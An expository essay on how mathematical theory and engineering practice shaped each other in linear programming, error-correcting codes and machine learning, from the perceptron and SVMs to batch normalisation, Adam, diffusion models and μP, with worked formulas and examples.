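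Their 2001 bound was far too high to describe real solvers. For n constraints, d variables and noise of size σ, it grew as σ⁻³⁰d⁵⁵n⁸⁶. Gradual improvements followed over two decades, some of them by Spielman and Huiberts with other colleagues. Then, in *Optimal Smoothed Analysis of the Simplex Method*, Bach and Huiberts (2025) found a version of the method that needs on the order of σ^(−1/2) d^(11/4) (log n)^(7/4) steps. If the noise shrinks to a hundredth of its size, the 2001 bound grows by a factor of 10⁶⁰ and the new one by a factor of 10. They also proved that no simplex method can depend less strongly on the noise, apart from logarithmic factors.

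Heiko Röglin of the University of Bonn told Quanta Magazine that this was the first really convincing explanation of the method's speed. Bach and Huiberts were less satisfied. In *Beyond Smoothed Analysis* (2025), they and two co-authors argue that adding noise to the data is a poor model of real problems. In most practical constraint tables, fewer than 0.1 per cent of the numbers are non-zero, but the noise makes all of them non-zero. Software manuals recommend entering data as precisely as possible, while smoothed analysis seems to imply that rougher data would help. In one standard test problem, random changes of 0.1 per cent to the coefficients of a single constraint made the original solution violate that constraint by 150 per cent on average.

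Bach and colleagues therefore began with the software, reading source code and manuals and interviewing developers. They found that every major modern solver adds tiny random amounts to the limits in a problem. Programmers did this because it made the solvers faster, but they had no theory of why. Bach and colleagues proved that a simplex method with such changes runs in polynomial time on suitably scaled problems, without any noise in the main table of data. Their proof still assumes exact arithmetic and a particular rule for choosing edges, because the mathematics would otherwise be too hard. The proof is closer to a mechanistic explanation than smoothed analysis, since it gives a reason that a feature of real programs helps.

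Industry had relied on the simplex method for more than 70 years by then. The risk was limited because the missing theory concerned speed, and a user can notice when a run takes too long and stop it. Von Neumann's duality theorem provides a way to check the answer, regardless of how it was found. In the furniture example, 3a + 2b + c can't exceed 2(a + b + c) + a, which is at most 2 × 50 + 20 = 120, so no plan can beat the one that the simplex method found.

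### Shannon's limit and the codes that approached it

An error-correcting code adds extra symbols to a message so that the receiver can repair damage from noise. Shannon worked out in 1948 how well any such code could do. For a channel with the standard kind of random noise (white Gaussian noise), his formula is

R < W log₂(1 + S/N),

where R is the number of message bits per second, W the bandwidth in hertz, S the signal power and N the noise power.

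Engineers compare codes by the energy they spend on each message bit, E_b = S/R, relative to the noise power per hertz, N₀ = N/W. If η stands for R/W, then S/N = ηE_b/N₀. Substituting this into Shannon's formula and rearranging gives

E_b/N₀ > (2^η − 1)/η.

A rate-½ code sends two symbols for every message bit. A channel of bandwidth W can carry up to 2W symbols a second, or W message bits, so η = 1. The right-hand side is then (2 − 1)/1 = 1. Engineers express such ratios in decibels, as ten times the logarithm to base 10, which makes the limit 0 dB. Most of these codes use only two signal levels, which raises the limit by less than 0.2 dB (Costello and Forney, 2006, *Channel Coding*). Without any code, a sender needs 9.6 dB to limit errors to one bit in 100,000, or about nine times as much energy per bit as the 0 dB limit.

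Shannon also proved that a long code chosen at random would almost certainly come close to the limit. This was little help to engineers, because a straightforward decoder would have to compare the received signal with every possible message. For a message of 1,000 bits, the number of possibilities has 302 digits.

Over the next two decades, most coding theorists used algebra to design codes in which any two valid messages differ in as many places as possible. If they differ in at least d places, the receiver can correct any (d − 1)/2 errors when d is odd. Compact discs later relied on codes of this family. But Costello and Forney explain that maximizing this minimum difference was the wrong goal for approaching Shannon's limit. The usual decoders also rounded each received signal to a 0 or a 1 first, which wasted 2 to 3 dB by discarding information about how doubtful each symbol was. In a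 notorious talk at a 1971 workshop, Ned Weldon declared that coding was dead and compared his fellow theorists to rats in a crowded pen. Irwin Jacobs stood up at the back, held up an integrated circuit and said that it was the future of coding.

Jacobs's company later built decoders that used an algorithm by Andrew Viterbi. Viterbi had devised it in 1967 to prove a theorem, and Jerry Heller at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory then realised it was practical. The algorithm saved about 6 dB compared with sending without a code, but a gap of several decibels remained.

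In 1993 Claude Berrou, Alain Glavieux and Punya Thitimajshima closed most of the gap to Shannon's limit with turbo codes. In their simulations a rate-½ code reached one error in 100,000 bits at 0.7 dB, about 17 per cent more energy than the 0 dB limit. The sender encodes the message twice with simple codes, shuffling the bits before the second encoding. The receiver has a decoder for each encoding. One estimates how likely each bit is to be a 1 and passes its estimates to the other, which improves them and passes them back, and this repeats for many rounds. Some theorists at first suspected a mistake in the simulations. Berrou later described the design as an empirical assembly of existing parts. One of those parts was a decoding algorithm that theorists had published in 1974. Engineers had made little use of it because Viterbi's algorithm was simpler and worked about as well.

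Turbo codes also renewed interest in low-density parity-check codes, which Robert Gallager had proposed in his doctoral thesis around 1960, along with a similar way of decoding them in rounds. Codex, a company founded partly on other codes of his, never seriously considered building them. David MacKay and others revived them in the mid-1990s, and theorists then learned to calculate how well they would work.

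The calculation is simplest for a channel on which each symbol either arrives correctly or goes missing, with probability ε. In one of Gallager's codes each symbol belongs to three checks, and each check requires six symbols to have an even sum. Let x be the chance that a symbol is still unknown when the decoder uses it in a check. Another check can reveal that symbol only if its five other symbols are known, which has probability (1 − x)⁵. The symbol stays unknown if it went missing originally and neither of its two other checks reveals it. After another round, for a very long code, the chance is therefore

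x_new = ε(1 − (1 − x)⁵)².

Repeating this drives x to zero if ε is below about 0.43 and otherwise leaves it above zero. Shannon's limit for a rate-½ code on this channel is 0.5. Designers could calculate how to bring the threshold closer to that limit by varying the number of checks per symbol. In 2001 Sae-Young Chung and colleagues used the same approach for Gaussian noise and designed a rate-½ code with a calculated threshold within 0.0045 dB of the Shannon limit for that channel.

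Erdal Arıkan's polar codes, published in 2009, came directly from a proof. He combined two uses of a channel so that the receiver decodes one bit first and uses it to help decode the other. If the channel loses each symbol with probability ε, the first bit is lost with probability 2ε − ε² and the second with probability ε². At ε = 0.5 these are 0.75 and 0.25. When the sender repeats the step many times, almost every bit position becomes either nearly perfect or nearly useless, and the sender puts the message in the nearly perfect ones. Arıkan proved that this reaches Shannon's limit with a manageable amount of computation. The codes did less well at practical lengths until Ido Tal and Alexander Vardy improved the decoder by having it keep a list of likely messages. Third- and fourth-generation mobile networks used turbo codes, while the fifth generation uses low-density parity-check codes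 for data and polar codes for control signals.

### A division of labour

Theorists often contributed a limit or a target. Shannon showed engineers how much they could still improve, and Diffie and Hellman described public-key encryption before anyone outside the secret services had a working example. Builders found methods that theorists had missed or dismissed, including turbo codes and the edge-following method that Dantzig himself had thought hopeless. Theorists sometimes supplied methods too. Codd and Arıkan provided designs as well as goals, and Viterbi's practical algorithm began as a step in a proof.

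It also depended on an exact definition of success. An engineer testing an error-correcting code can count wrong bits and compare the result with Shannon's limit, and a solver's user can check that a plan is the best one possible. Secrecy is harder to check, so cryptographers have relied more on theory. Builders can safely proceed without an explanation of why a system works when they can recognise a failure and tolerate its consequences.

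## Did theory help or hold back AI before 2012?

Neural networks had a theoretical guarantee almost from the start. In 1957 Frank Rosenblatt, a psychologist at the Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory, began work on the perceptron, a machine that learned to sort images into classes. The Mark I, the version he built with US military money, had a crude 400-pixel camera, 512 adjustable weights and eight outputs, according to *Between the Booms* in Communications of the ACM.

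### The perceptron and its guarantee

A perceptron with two inputs computes w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ and outputs yes if the sum is above a threshold t. The training rule changes the weights only after a mistake. It adds the inputs to the weights when the perceptron wrongly outputs no, and subtracts them when it wrongly outputs yes. The rule treats the threshold as one more weight. Rosenblatt claimed that if any weights classify all the training examples correctly, this rule will find such weights after a finite number of corrections. Marvin Minsky, a former schoolmate who became his chief critic, later admitted that he had not believed this at first but that it was true (quoted in Olazaran, 1991, *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research*).

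In 1962 Albert Novikoff published a proof that also limits the number of mistakes. Treat each example as an arrow whose coordinates are its inputs. Suppose that no arrow is longer than R, and that some flat boundary separates the two classes with a gap of at least γ on each side. Then the perceptron makes at most

(R/γ)²

mistakes. Each correction moves the weights at least γ in the direction of a correct solution, so after k mistakes they have moved at least kγ that way. But the perceptron only makes a correction when its weights point the wrong way for the example, and for that reason the squared length of the weights grows by at most R² each time. Their length after k mistakes is therefore at most R√k. Since kγ can't exceed R√k, k can't exceed (R/γ)². With R = 10 and γ = 0.5, the limit is 400 mistakes, no matter how many examples or inputs there are. With a gap a tenth as wide, it is 40,000.

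All this assumes that a separating boundary exists, and for some very simple tasks it doesn't. One is "exclusive or", where the answer is yes when exactly one of two inputs is 1. To get this right, a perceptron must answer no to (0, 0), so t is at least 0. It must answer yes to (1, 0) and (0, 1), so w₁ and w₂ are each greater than t. Their sum is then greater than 2t, and therefore greater than t, so the perceptron wrongly answers yes to (1, 1) as well, and no amount of training can fix this.

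Minsky and Seymour Papert, a mathematician, made such limits famous in their book *Perceptrons* (1969), but researchers already knew about exclusive or. J. K. Hawkins had used it as an example in a 1961 review, and Rosenblatt listed fifteen unsolved problems with his machines the following year. Minsky and Papert added proofs about larger tasks. They showed, for example, that a perceptron can tell whether an image has an odd number of black squares only if at least one of its detectors looks at the whole image.

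A second layer solves the exclusive-or problem. If an extra unit h detects when both inputs are 1, then x₁ + x₂ − 2h is above ½ exactly when one input is 1 and the other is 0. But nobody in the 1960s had a reliable way to train more than one layer, and Rosenblatt's guarantee didn't cover it. Minsky and Papert wrote that in their "intuitive judgement" the extension to more layers was sterile. Unlike the theorems in their book, this claim was unproven, and Olazaran considers it the weakest point in their case.

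### What the book did to funding

Neural networks had lost most of their funding before *Perceptrons* came out, although popular accounts say the book ended it. Minsky said in 1981 that thousands of papers on perceptrons had appeared before the book and that it "put a stop to those". But the neural network project at the Stanford Research Institute had run out of funds in 1966, and its members had moved into robotics. Bernard Widrow's group at Stanford University had turned to filters for antennas and telephone lines. Marvin Denicoff, who worked at the Office of Naval Research, Rosenblatt's main sponsor, told Olazaran that Rosenblatt had failed to attract more money well before the book, partly because he wasn't offering large practical benefits. *Notes for a talk on the history of neural networks* (Liu, 2024) reproduces an interview in which Michael Arbib, another researcher of the time,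 also thought that funders' priorities had already shifted.

The book's arguments may still have done harm before it was printed, because Minsky had been making them at conferences since the late 1950s. He and Papert also wanted to affect funding. Papert wrote in 1988 that they were driven partly by seeing money and effort "dissipated" on misleading applications of neural networks. Symbolic AI, in which programmers write explicit rules for manipulating symbols, benefited most, and it had the backing of the Pentagon's research agency, ARPA. In a 1996 article, Olazaran argued that people came to read the book as a refutation of all neural networks because of the rise of symbolic AI.

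The theorems were correct, and researchers who wanted to improve the single-layer perceptron could learn a lot from them. But people did damage by applying them to networks they did not cover. Communications of the ACM notes that citations of neural network research fell far behind those of symbolic AI in the 1970s and 1980s.

### A training method without a guarantee

The missing method was backpropagation. It starts with the error at the network's output and works backwards through the layers, using the chain rule of calculus to find how much each weight contributed. Gradient descent can then adjust all the layers together. Backpropagation requires units whose output changes smoothly, whereas most early machines used units that were either on or off. It also has no guarantee like Rosenblatt's. The loss of a multilayer network can have several low points, called local minima, so gradient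 descent could in principle settle in one that is well above the lowest.

Paul Werbos worked out backpropagation for his doctorate at Harvard in the early 1970s. In an interview quoted by Liu, he recalls that his committee told him to "prove some theorems first". When he came back with a simpler version, they agreed that it would work but thought it too trivial for a Harvard thesis. Geoffrey Hinton, who later led the revival of neural networks, also dismissed the method in the early 1980s, partly because he thought it would get stuck in local minima, with "no guarantee" of finding the best solution. He tried it only after a method he found more elegant had failed in practice. In 1986 Hinton, David Rumelhart and Ronald Williams published the paper that made backpropagation popular.

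These are memories from people with a stake in the story, but Hinton's counts for more because he was describing his own mistake. His theoretical objection was true, since there was no guarantee, but it was little help in predicting whether the method would work.

### Vapnik, Chervonenkis and the support vector machine

During the same decades, other researchers got practical methods out of theory. Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis, working in Moscow in the 1960s, wanted to know when a rule that fits past cases will also fit new ones. They found that this depends on how flexible the available rules are. The VC dimension, named after them, measures this flexibility as the largest number of points that a family of rules can divide into two classes in every possible way. For straight lines on a flat page, it is three. A line can divide the corners of a triangle in all eight ways, but no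 line can separate one diagonal pair of a square's corners from the other, which is the exclusive-or problem again.

If h is the VC dimension and n the number of training cases, then with probability 1 − δ every rule in the family satisfies

error on new cases ≤ training error + √[(h(ln(2n/h) + 1) + ln(4/δ))/n].

The new cases must come from the same source as the old ones, but the source can be anything. With 10,000 cases, h = 3 and δ = 0.05, the last term is about 0.06, so a rule with no training errors will be wrong on at most 6 per cent of new cases. With h = 1,000, the term is about 0.63, which makes the guarantee useless. A designer should therefore limit the flexibility of the rules to match the amount of data.

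The support vector machine, or SVM, does this by choosing the boundary with the widest gap between the classes. For boundaries that must leave a gap of γ on each side, the VC dimension is at most (R/γ)² + 1, however many inputs there are. This is almost the same expression as the limit on the perceptron's mistakes. To find the widest gap, the computer solves

minimise ½‖w‖² subject to yᵢ(w·xᵢ + b) ≥ 1 for every case i,

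where w is the list of weights, b sets the threshold and yᵢ is +1 or −1 depending on the class. This problem is convex, which means that it has no local minima other than the best solution, so the computer is certain to find the best boundary.

In 1992 Bernhard Boser, Isabelle Guyon and Vapnik, all at Bell Labs, extended the method to curved boundaries. A flat boundary can handle exclusive or if the product x₁x₂ is added as a third input. For a 784-pixel image, adding a constant and the product of every pair of pixels, including each pixel with itself, gives 308,505 inputs, which would be slow to handle directly. But the method only needs to compare two images at a time, and if the inputs are suitably scaled, (1 + x·z)² gives the comparison of images x and z from their original 784 pixel values. Such formulas are called kernels.

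Parts of the method came before the theory. Vapnik had an early widest-gap method by 1963, before he and Chervonenkis published their general theorem, and other Soviet researchers had used kernels by 1964. But the theory gave a reason to prefer wide gaps and to expect that hundreds of thousands of inputs would not ruin the results. An engineer relying on common sense would probably have tried to reduce the number of inputs.

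### From weak learners to face detection

Boosting is a clearer case of theory producing a method, because it began as a question about definitions. In 1984 Leslie Valiant defined successful learning as reaching any desired accuracy, with high probability, on data from any source. In the late 1980s he and Michael Kearns asked whether a weak learner, which only has to do slightly better than guessing, could be turned into a strong one that meets this definition. Robert Schapire proved in 1990 that it always could, and his proof contained a procedure for doing it. In 1995 he and Yoav Freund published a practical version called AdaBoost.

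AdaBoost combines simple rules, adding one per round, and gives every training case a weight. Suppose there are 1,000 cases of equal weight and the first rule gets 400 wrong. AdaBoost raises the weights of those 400 and lowers the others until each group has half the total weight. On the new weights, the first rule is no better than a coin toss, so the second rule has to capture something the first one missed. After T rounds, the rules vote, and the more accurate ones get more votes.

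If each rule beats guessing by at least γ on the weighted cases, the committee's training error is at most

exp(−2Tγ²).

If every rule is right 60 per cent of the time, an edge of γ = 0.1, the bound is exp(−0.02T). It falls below 1 in 1,000 when T is greater than ln(1,000)/0.02, or about 345.4, so 346 rounds are enough. On a training set of 1,000 cases, the committee would then make no mistakes. The theorem does not guarantee that a rule with this edge exists in every round, and the bound covers only the training cases.

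AdaBoost did better than its theory predicted. More rounds make the committee more flexible, so by the reasoning behind the VC bound it should eventually overfit. Schapire and colleagues reported in 1998 that on one set of printed letters the training error reached zero after five rounds, but the error on new letters kept falling, from 8.4 per cent after five rounds to 3.1 per cent after 1,000. They explained this by showing that the later rounds widened the gap between the votes for the right and wrong answers, though other researchers disputed whether that was the whole explanation.

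Paul Viola and Michael Jones made boosting widely useful in 2001 with a face detector that ran at 15 frames a second on an ordinary computer. It used simple rules that compared the brightness of neighbouring rectangles, since the eyes, for example, are usually darker than the cheeks. Viola and Jones used AdaBoost to choose about 6,000 of these rules from a far larger pool, and arranged them in 38 stages. The first stages could rule out most of the image after a few comparisons, so each patch needed only about ten on average. Digital cameras later used detectors of this type. Theorists had supplied a way to choose and combine the rules, but the speed came mostly from the rectangles and the stages, which Viola and Jones engineered themselves.

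### Did the demand for guarantees cost ten years?

In the 2017 exchange with Rahimi, LeCun blamed the long neglect of neural networks on their lack of convergence guarantees. He had said much the same during that period. In *Who is afraid of non-convex loss functions?*, LeCun (2007) described an "acute convexivitis epidemic" among the researchers at NIPS, who he thought treated convexity as a virtue in itself. LeCun (2008) called SVMs and boosting useful but "shallow", because they combine fixed features instead of learning features in layers.

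He also had results from his group's tests on stereo photographs of toys, placed off-centre on cluttered backgrounds, with 291,600 images for training and 58,320 for testing. An SVM, the theorists' method, got 43.3 per cent of the test images wrong, while a convolutional network, a type LeCun had developed that searches for the same small patterns all over an image, got 7.8 per cent wrong. When the researchers removed the network's last layer and trained an SVM on the features the remaining layers had learned, the error fell to 5.9 per cent.

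This is strong evidence that some researchers were ignoring a better method, though it comes from LeCun's own network on his own group's images. The choice was less obvious on a more widely used test of handwritten digits. The same slides list error rates of 1.4 per cent for an SVM, 1.6 per cent for an ordinary two-layer network and 0.8 per cent for LeCun's convolutional network. But other people evidently doubted that they could match LeCun's result, because one slide includes a reply to the charge that "only Yann can do it". A researcher could have preferred SVMs because they were accurate and easy to reproduce, without caring about convergence proofs.

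Some people kept using neural networks. Banks used LeCun's networks to read cheques from the mid-1990s, and Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise* quotes an estimate that the networks once read more than 10 per cent of all cheques deposited in the United States. LeCun (2009) also lists work on face detection, object recognition and robot driving, published between 1994 and 2007. LeCun pointed out that people working on speech and handwriting were not afraid of non-convex methods. The resistance he described was strongest among machine-learning researchers.

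Neural network researchers also borrowed from the theorists. In LeCun's experience, training became reliable when a network was much larger than necessary and a penalty limited its weights. He said the field learned this from SVMs. In a results table from LeCun's lecture slides, a boosted version of one of his earlier digit-reading networks has an error rate of 0.7 per cent, compared with 0.8 per cent for that network's successor.

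The main rival explanation for the neglect is that neural networks needed more data and computing power than anyone had. According to Understanding AI, the results were poor when researchers tried them on larger and more complex images in the 1990s. LeCun's 1998 document-reading network had 60,000 adjustable weights. AlexNet, which changed most people's minds in 2012, had a similar design but 60 million weights.

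AlexNet learned from ImageNet, a collection of 14 million labelled images that Fei-Fei Li and her team released in 2009. Li's previous collection had about 9,000 images. She and a student calculated that labelling ImageNet with help from undergraduates would take more than 18 years, but workers hired through Amazon's Mechanical Turk website did it in two. Li recalls that people "did not believe in data", and a mentor told her that she had taken the idea too far. These doubts had little to do with convergence, and Li wasn't working on neural networks.

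From 2010 Li ran a yearly contest on a smaller set of 1.4 million images in 1,000 categories. Programs using SVMs won the first two contests, and the second winner barely improved on the first. In 2012 Hinton and his students Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever entered AlexNet. Each program could make five guesses per image, and AlexNet's guesses included the right answer 85 per cent of the time, 10 percentage points better than the previous year's winner.

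They had trained it on two graphics processors, chips made for video games that do many small calculations at once. Nvidia had opened its chips to other uses with its CUDA software in 2006. The training took five or six days, which according to Understanding AI was hundreds of times faster than on an ordinary processor. Even if an ordinary processor were only 200 times slower, the same training would have taken about three years.

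Opinion then changed quickly. In LeCun and Manyika (2026), *Learning Abstractions*, LeCun recalls that nearly every mobile speech recogniser used a neural network within eighteen months of the first papers showing an improvement, and that convolutional networks spread through image recognition within months in 2013. Nobody had proved in the meantime that training a deep network would find the best solution, and classical bounds gave no reason to expect that a network with 60 million weights would generalise. Researchers therefore seem to have been waiting for a clear win on a benchmark they trusted rather than for guarantees, and until 2012 they had not seen such a win in image recognition.

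The dates also suggest that the avoidable delay was shorter than ten years. Suitable chips and software were available from about 2006 and ImageNet from 2009, so for large-scale image recognition the delay was probably closer to three years. It could have been longer, since a bigger community of neural network researchers might have pushed someone to collect the data sooner. Networks had already won by a wide margin on a medium-sized problem, LeCun's toy images, in 2007, and researchers less attached to convexity might have followed that up.

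## Which deep learning methods came from theory, and which were explained later?

AlexNet's win in 2012 brought many more people into deep learning, and over the next decade they produced most of the methods that developers now use to train large models. Some of these methods came with explanations or proofs that turned out to be wrong. Others started as mathematics. Developers used measured trends to decide how large to make a model.

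### Batch normalisation

Deep networks were slow to train in the early 2010s, and a slightly wrong learning rate could ruin a run. In *Batch Normalization*, Ioffe and Szegedy (2015) blamed these problems on what they called internal covariate shift. A layer's inputs change whenever training adjusts the weights of earlier layers, so the layer has to keep adapting to new inputs while it is still learning from the old ones.

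Their remedy was to hold the inputs steady. Training usually works through the data in small groups of examples called mini-batches. For each neuron, batch normalisation takes the values x across the mini-batch, finds their mean μ and standard deviation s, and replaces each value with

y = γ(x − μ)/s + β,

where γ and β are two extra numbers that the network learns. If a neuron's values for four images are 2, 4, 6 and 8, the mean is 5 and the standard deviation about 2.24, so (x − μ)/s comes to −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. Had a change in the earlier layers doubled all four values, the result would be the same.

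With batch normalisation, Ioffe and Szegedy matched the accuracy of a leading image classifier in one-fourteenth of the training steps. When they combined the predictions of several networks, the five best guesses missed the correct label for 4.9 per cent of ImageNet images, compared with about 15 per cent for AlexNet. Batch normalisation soon became a default, and most people also accepted Ioffe and Szegedy's explanation of why it worked.

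Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2018) tested that explanation in *How Does Batch Normalization Help Optimization?* If the method helps because it steadies the inputs, unsettling them again should remove the benefit. After the normalisation, they added random noise whose average and spread changed at every step. This made the inputs less steady than in an ordinary network without normalisation, but the noisy network still trained almost as well as the normalised one and much better than the ordinary one. The same amount of noise stopped an ordinary network from training.

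In case the original definition of internal covariate shift was too narrow, they also measured how much a layer's gradient changed when the layers before it were updated. By this broader measure, networks with batch normalisation often had more shift than those without.

Santurkar and colleagues proposed instead that batch normalisation makes the loss smoother. The gradient then changes less from one point to another, so training can safely take longer steps. They found that early in training, the change in the gradient along each step was nearly 100 times smaller in normalised networks. Other kinds of normalisation gave similar benefits without steadying the inputs. Their noise experiment is strong evidence against the 2015 explanation, but the evidence for their own is weaker. The sharpest curvature also depends on the learning rate, so smoothness does not depend only on the network's design.

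The false explanation did little harm to users, who could see that training was faster, but it mattered more to researchers trying to improve the method. *Normalization Propagation* (2016) presented a replacement designed to remove internal covariate shift without relying on mini-batches. Avoiding mini-batches was useful in practice, since batch normalisation cannot work on one example at a time, but internal covariate shift was probably not the important effect. Trying to remove it was the kind of wasted effort that Mokyr described. Today's language models mostly normalise the values within each example instead, though many image networks still use batch normalisation.

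### Adam and its faulty proof

Adam, which Diederik Kingma and Jimmy Ba published in 2015, is a form of gradient descent that adjusts the step size separately for each weight. It keeps two running averages, one of the weight's recent gradients g and one of their squares:

m ← β₁m + (1 − β₁)g

v ← β₂v + (1 − β₂)g²

θ ← θ − ηm/√v.

Here θ is the weight, η is the learning rate, and β₁ and β₂ determine how slowly past gradients fade from the averages. Dividing by √v makes a weight with consistently small gradients move about as fast as one with large gradients. Users typically set β₁ to 0.9 and β₂ to 0.999.

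Kingma and Ba's paper introducing Adam included a proof that it converges on convex problems. *On the Convergence of Adam and Beyond* (Reddi, Kale and Kumar, 2019) showed that the proof contains a mistake. It assumed that the step size factor η/√v never grows, but v is a moving average of squared gradients, so η/√v can grow as the effect of a large gradient fades.

"On the Convergence of Adam and Beyond" gives a simple problem on which Adam fails. The problem has one weight, x, which must stay between −1 and 1. The slope of the loss is 3 at every third step and −1 at the two steps in between. The slopes in each cycle add up to 1, so the best answer is x = −1. Ordinary gradient descent with learning rate η moves x left by 3η and then right by 2η, so each cycle brings it η closer to −1.

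With β₁ = 0 and β₂ = 0.1, once the averages settle, Adam divides the slope of 3 by about 2.86 and moves 1.05η to the left. It divides the next two slopes by about 1.31 and 1.04, and moves 0.76η and 0.97η to the right. Because Adam shrinks the rare large gradient most, even though that gradient is the informative one, the net movement is 0.68η per cycle in the wrong direction, and Adam ends up at x = 1, the worst point available.

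A β₂ of 0.1 gives a much shorter memory than people normally use. But Reddi and colleagues also proved that for any fixed settings in the usual range, there is a problem on which Adam fails. They proposed a variant, AMSGrad, which divides by the largest v so far, so the step size never grows. Tran and Le (2019) then found an error in AMSGrad's proof too, and corrected it in *On the Convergence Proof of AMSGrad and a New Version*.

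Practitioners largely kept using Adam. According to *On the Convergence of Adam, Revisited* (2026), it still appears to be more widely used than AMSGrad, even though AMSGrad has better guarantees. Later theory suggests that this was reasonable. *Adam Can Converge Without Any Modification On Update Rules* (2022) points out that in the general counterexample, the adversary chooses the problem after seeing Adam's settings. Practitioners instead adjust the settings to suit their problem. According to *On the Principles Behind Neural Network Optimizers* (2026), this does not require separate settings for every weight, although Reddi and colleagues had feared it would. However, the guarantee for the general case in *Adam Converges Without Any Modification On Update Rules* (2026) does not ensure that Adam will reach a point where the gradient is exactly zero.

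Adam's users could watch the loss fall and restart training if it didn't, so they weren't really relying on the convergence proof. Finding the error in it was still useful, because the counterexample showed one way Adam can fail and gave a reason to prefer a large β₂, which practitioners had already found to work better.

### Why large networks generalise

Many successful networks had far more weights than training examples and still did well on new data, which Vapnik and Chervonenkis's bounds could not explain. One possible explanation was that the networks were simpler in practice than their number of weights implied. Another was that regularisation, such as penalising large weights, discouraged overfitting.

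*Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (Zhang, Bengio and colleagues, 2016) reported an experiment that counted against both answers. The team included Recht, who gave the "alchemy" speech with Rahimi a year later. They replaced the training labels in CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, with random ones. A picture of a frog might be labelled "truck", so a network could fit the training data only by memorizing the labels.

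A small version of the Inception image classifier, with about 1.6 million weights, matched the random labels on all 50,000 training images, but scored 9.8 per cent on the test images, about what guessing would give. The network and training settings were the same as for the correct labels, and training took only modestly longer. On ImageNet, a larger network matched 95 per cent of more than a million random labels drawn from 1,000 categories.

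With the true labels and no regularisation, the small network generalised well, scoring 100 per cent on the training images and 85.8 per cent on the test images. Regularisation raised the test score to about 89 per cent.

The experiment shows why the classical bounds are uninformative here. Each bound adds a complexity term to the training error, and that term depends on the network's flexibility and the number of examples, but not on whether the labels make sense. With random labels, the training error was zero and the error on new cases was about 90 per cent, so the complexity term must be at least about 0.9 for the bound to hold. The term is the same with the true labels, because the network and the number of images are the same. The bound therefore can't guarantee an error below about 90 per cent, although the error with the true labels was about 14 per cent.

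A more refined measure, Rademacher complexity, has the same problem. For a task with two classes, labelled +1 and −1, it is

R = E[max over h of (1/n) Σ σᵢh(xᵢ)],

where n is the number of examples, each σᵢ is a random label, h(xᵢ) is a network's answer for example i, and the maximum is over all the networks that the design allows. In other words, it measures how well the best of them can fit random labels. If some network can fit any labels perfectly, R is 1, its highest possible value, and the bound says nothing.

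The theorems are still true, but they are weak because they hold for any data and for every network of a given design, including networks that memorise. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) explains why it is hard to strengthen them by assuming that the networks are effectively simple. A simple family of rules could not have fitted the random labels.

A useful account therefore has to consider the data and the particular solution that training finds. Zhang and colleagues suggested that gradient descent may favour simple solutions, and showed that in linear models it picks one with small weights. In 2017 Gintare Karolina Dziugaite and Daniel Roy used the solution that training had found to obtain an error bound that was better than guessing for networks with more weights than training examples, though only on a simplified digit-reading task. As of 2026, Simon and colleagues still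 say that neural networks generalise better than the classical approaches can guarantee or explain. Developers still rely on tests with held-back data instead of theoretical guarantees.

### Diffusion models

Diffusion models, which many image and video generators use, came from physics. *Deep Unsupervised Learning using Nonequilibrium Thermodynamics* (Sohl-Dickstein et al., 2015) borrowed an idea from the study of systems that are still changing, such as a drop of ink spreading through water. Adding noise to an image a little at a time destroys its structure. A network that learned to undo each small step could start from pure noise and produce a new image.

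One step of the noising process is

x_t = √(1 − β_t) x_(t−1) + √β_t ε,

where x_t is the image after t steps, ε is fresh random noise and β_t, a small number, sets how much of it to add. The mathematics of diffusion supplies the crucial fact. If each step is small enough, the reverse step has the same simple form, a bell curve around some average image. The network only has to learn that average, which is far easier than learning to produce a whole image at once.

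The early images were worse than those from other methods. That changed in 2020, when Jonathan Ho, Ajay Jain and Pieter Abbeel trained a network to predict the noise in a noisy image. They used 1,000 steps, with β_t rising from 0.0001 to 0.02. Each step multiplies the image by √(1 − β_t), so less than 1 per cent of its original strength remains after the last step, and a generator can start from pure noise.

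Ho and colleagues also departed from the theory. The original derivation weighted some noise levels more than others, and they found that the images looked better without those weights. They used the theory to decide what to train, but chose the network and the exact loss by experiment. Theoretical work continued the same year, when Yang Song and colleagues described the process with continuous-time equations, which made it possible to generate images in fewer steps (cited in *Beyond Equilibrium*, 2025).

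Researchers probably would not have arrived at diffusion models by gradually improving the image generators of 2014, because destroying an image with noise is not an obvious first step toward generating one. The theory was valuable because it gave people a reason to keep working on the approach when its first results were unimpressive.

### Maximal update parametrisation

Maximal update parametrisation, or μP, deals with the problem of choosing the learning rate and similar settings, called hyperparameters, for large models. Developers mostly choose these settings by trying several values, which they can't do with a model that they can afford to train only once. The best learning rate for a small model is usually wrong for a large one, so trying the values on a small model first doesn't usually help.

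Greg Yang, then at Microsoft, worked out why by studying networks whose width, the number of neurons in each layer, tends to infinity. *An Empirical Study of μP Learning Rate Transfer* (2024) lists the papers, called Tensor Programs, in which he and others developed this theory. The early papers were pure mathematics about what infinitely wide networks compute.

The main argument is short. Take a neuron in a middle layer that receives n inputs, each of a size around 1.

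Before training, a neuron with n inputs has random weights of size about 1/√n. It multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the n products. About half the products are positive and half negative, so they mostly cancel, and the sum is only about √n times the size of a typical product. If the inputs are of size about 1, the neuron's output is about √n × 1/√n = 1, however wide the network is.

By contrast, training changes the weights in a coordinated way. Adam moves each weight by roughly η, and the signs of these moves line up with the inputs to push the output in a useful direction. The changes don't cancel, so the output moves by about n × η. If a developer widens the layers from 256 neurons to 8,192 and keeps the same learning rate, each neuron's output changes 32 times as much in one step, and training may diverge.

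Dividing the learning rate by 32 everywhere would make it too low for the first layer, whose number of inputs does not grow with the width. μP therefore sets a separate rule for each kind of layer. With Adam, the learning rate for the middle layers is proportional to 1/n, the rate for the first layer stays constant, and the last layer starts with smaller weights than usual. The name refers to the result that every layer learns as fast as it can without its outputs growing out of control as the network widens.

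Under these rules, the best settings should stay nearly the same at every width, so a developer can find them on a small model and copy them to a large one. In *Tensor Programs V*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2022) tested this on transformers, the type of network behind today's language models. They tuned a model with 40 million parameters (adjustable weights) and transferred the settings to one with 6.7 billion. The larger model outperformed the published results for the GPT-3 model of the same size from OpenAI, and the tuning took 7 per cent as much computation as training the larger model once. They also tuned a 13-million-parameter model and used its settings for BERT-large, which has 350 million parameters. This beat the published results for BERT-large, and the tuning took about as much computation as training BERT-large once.

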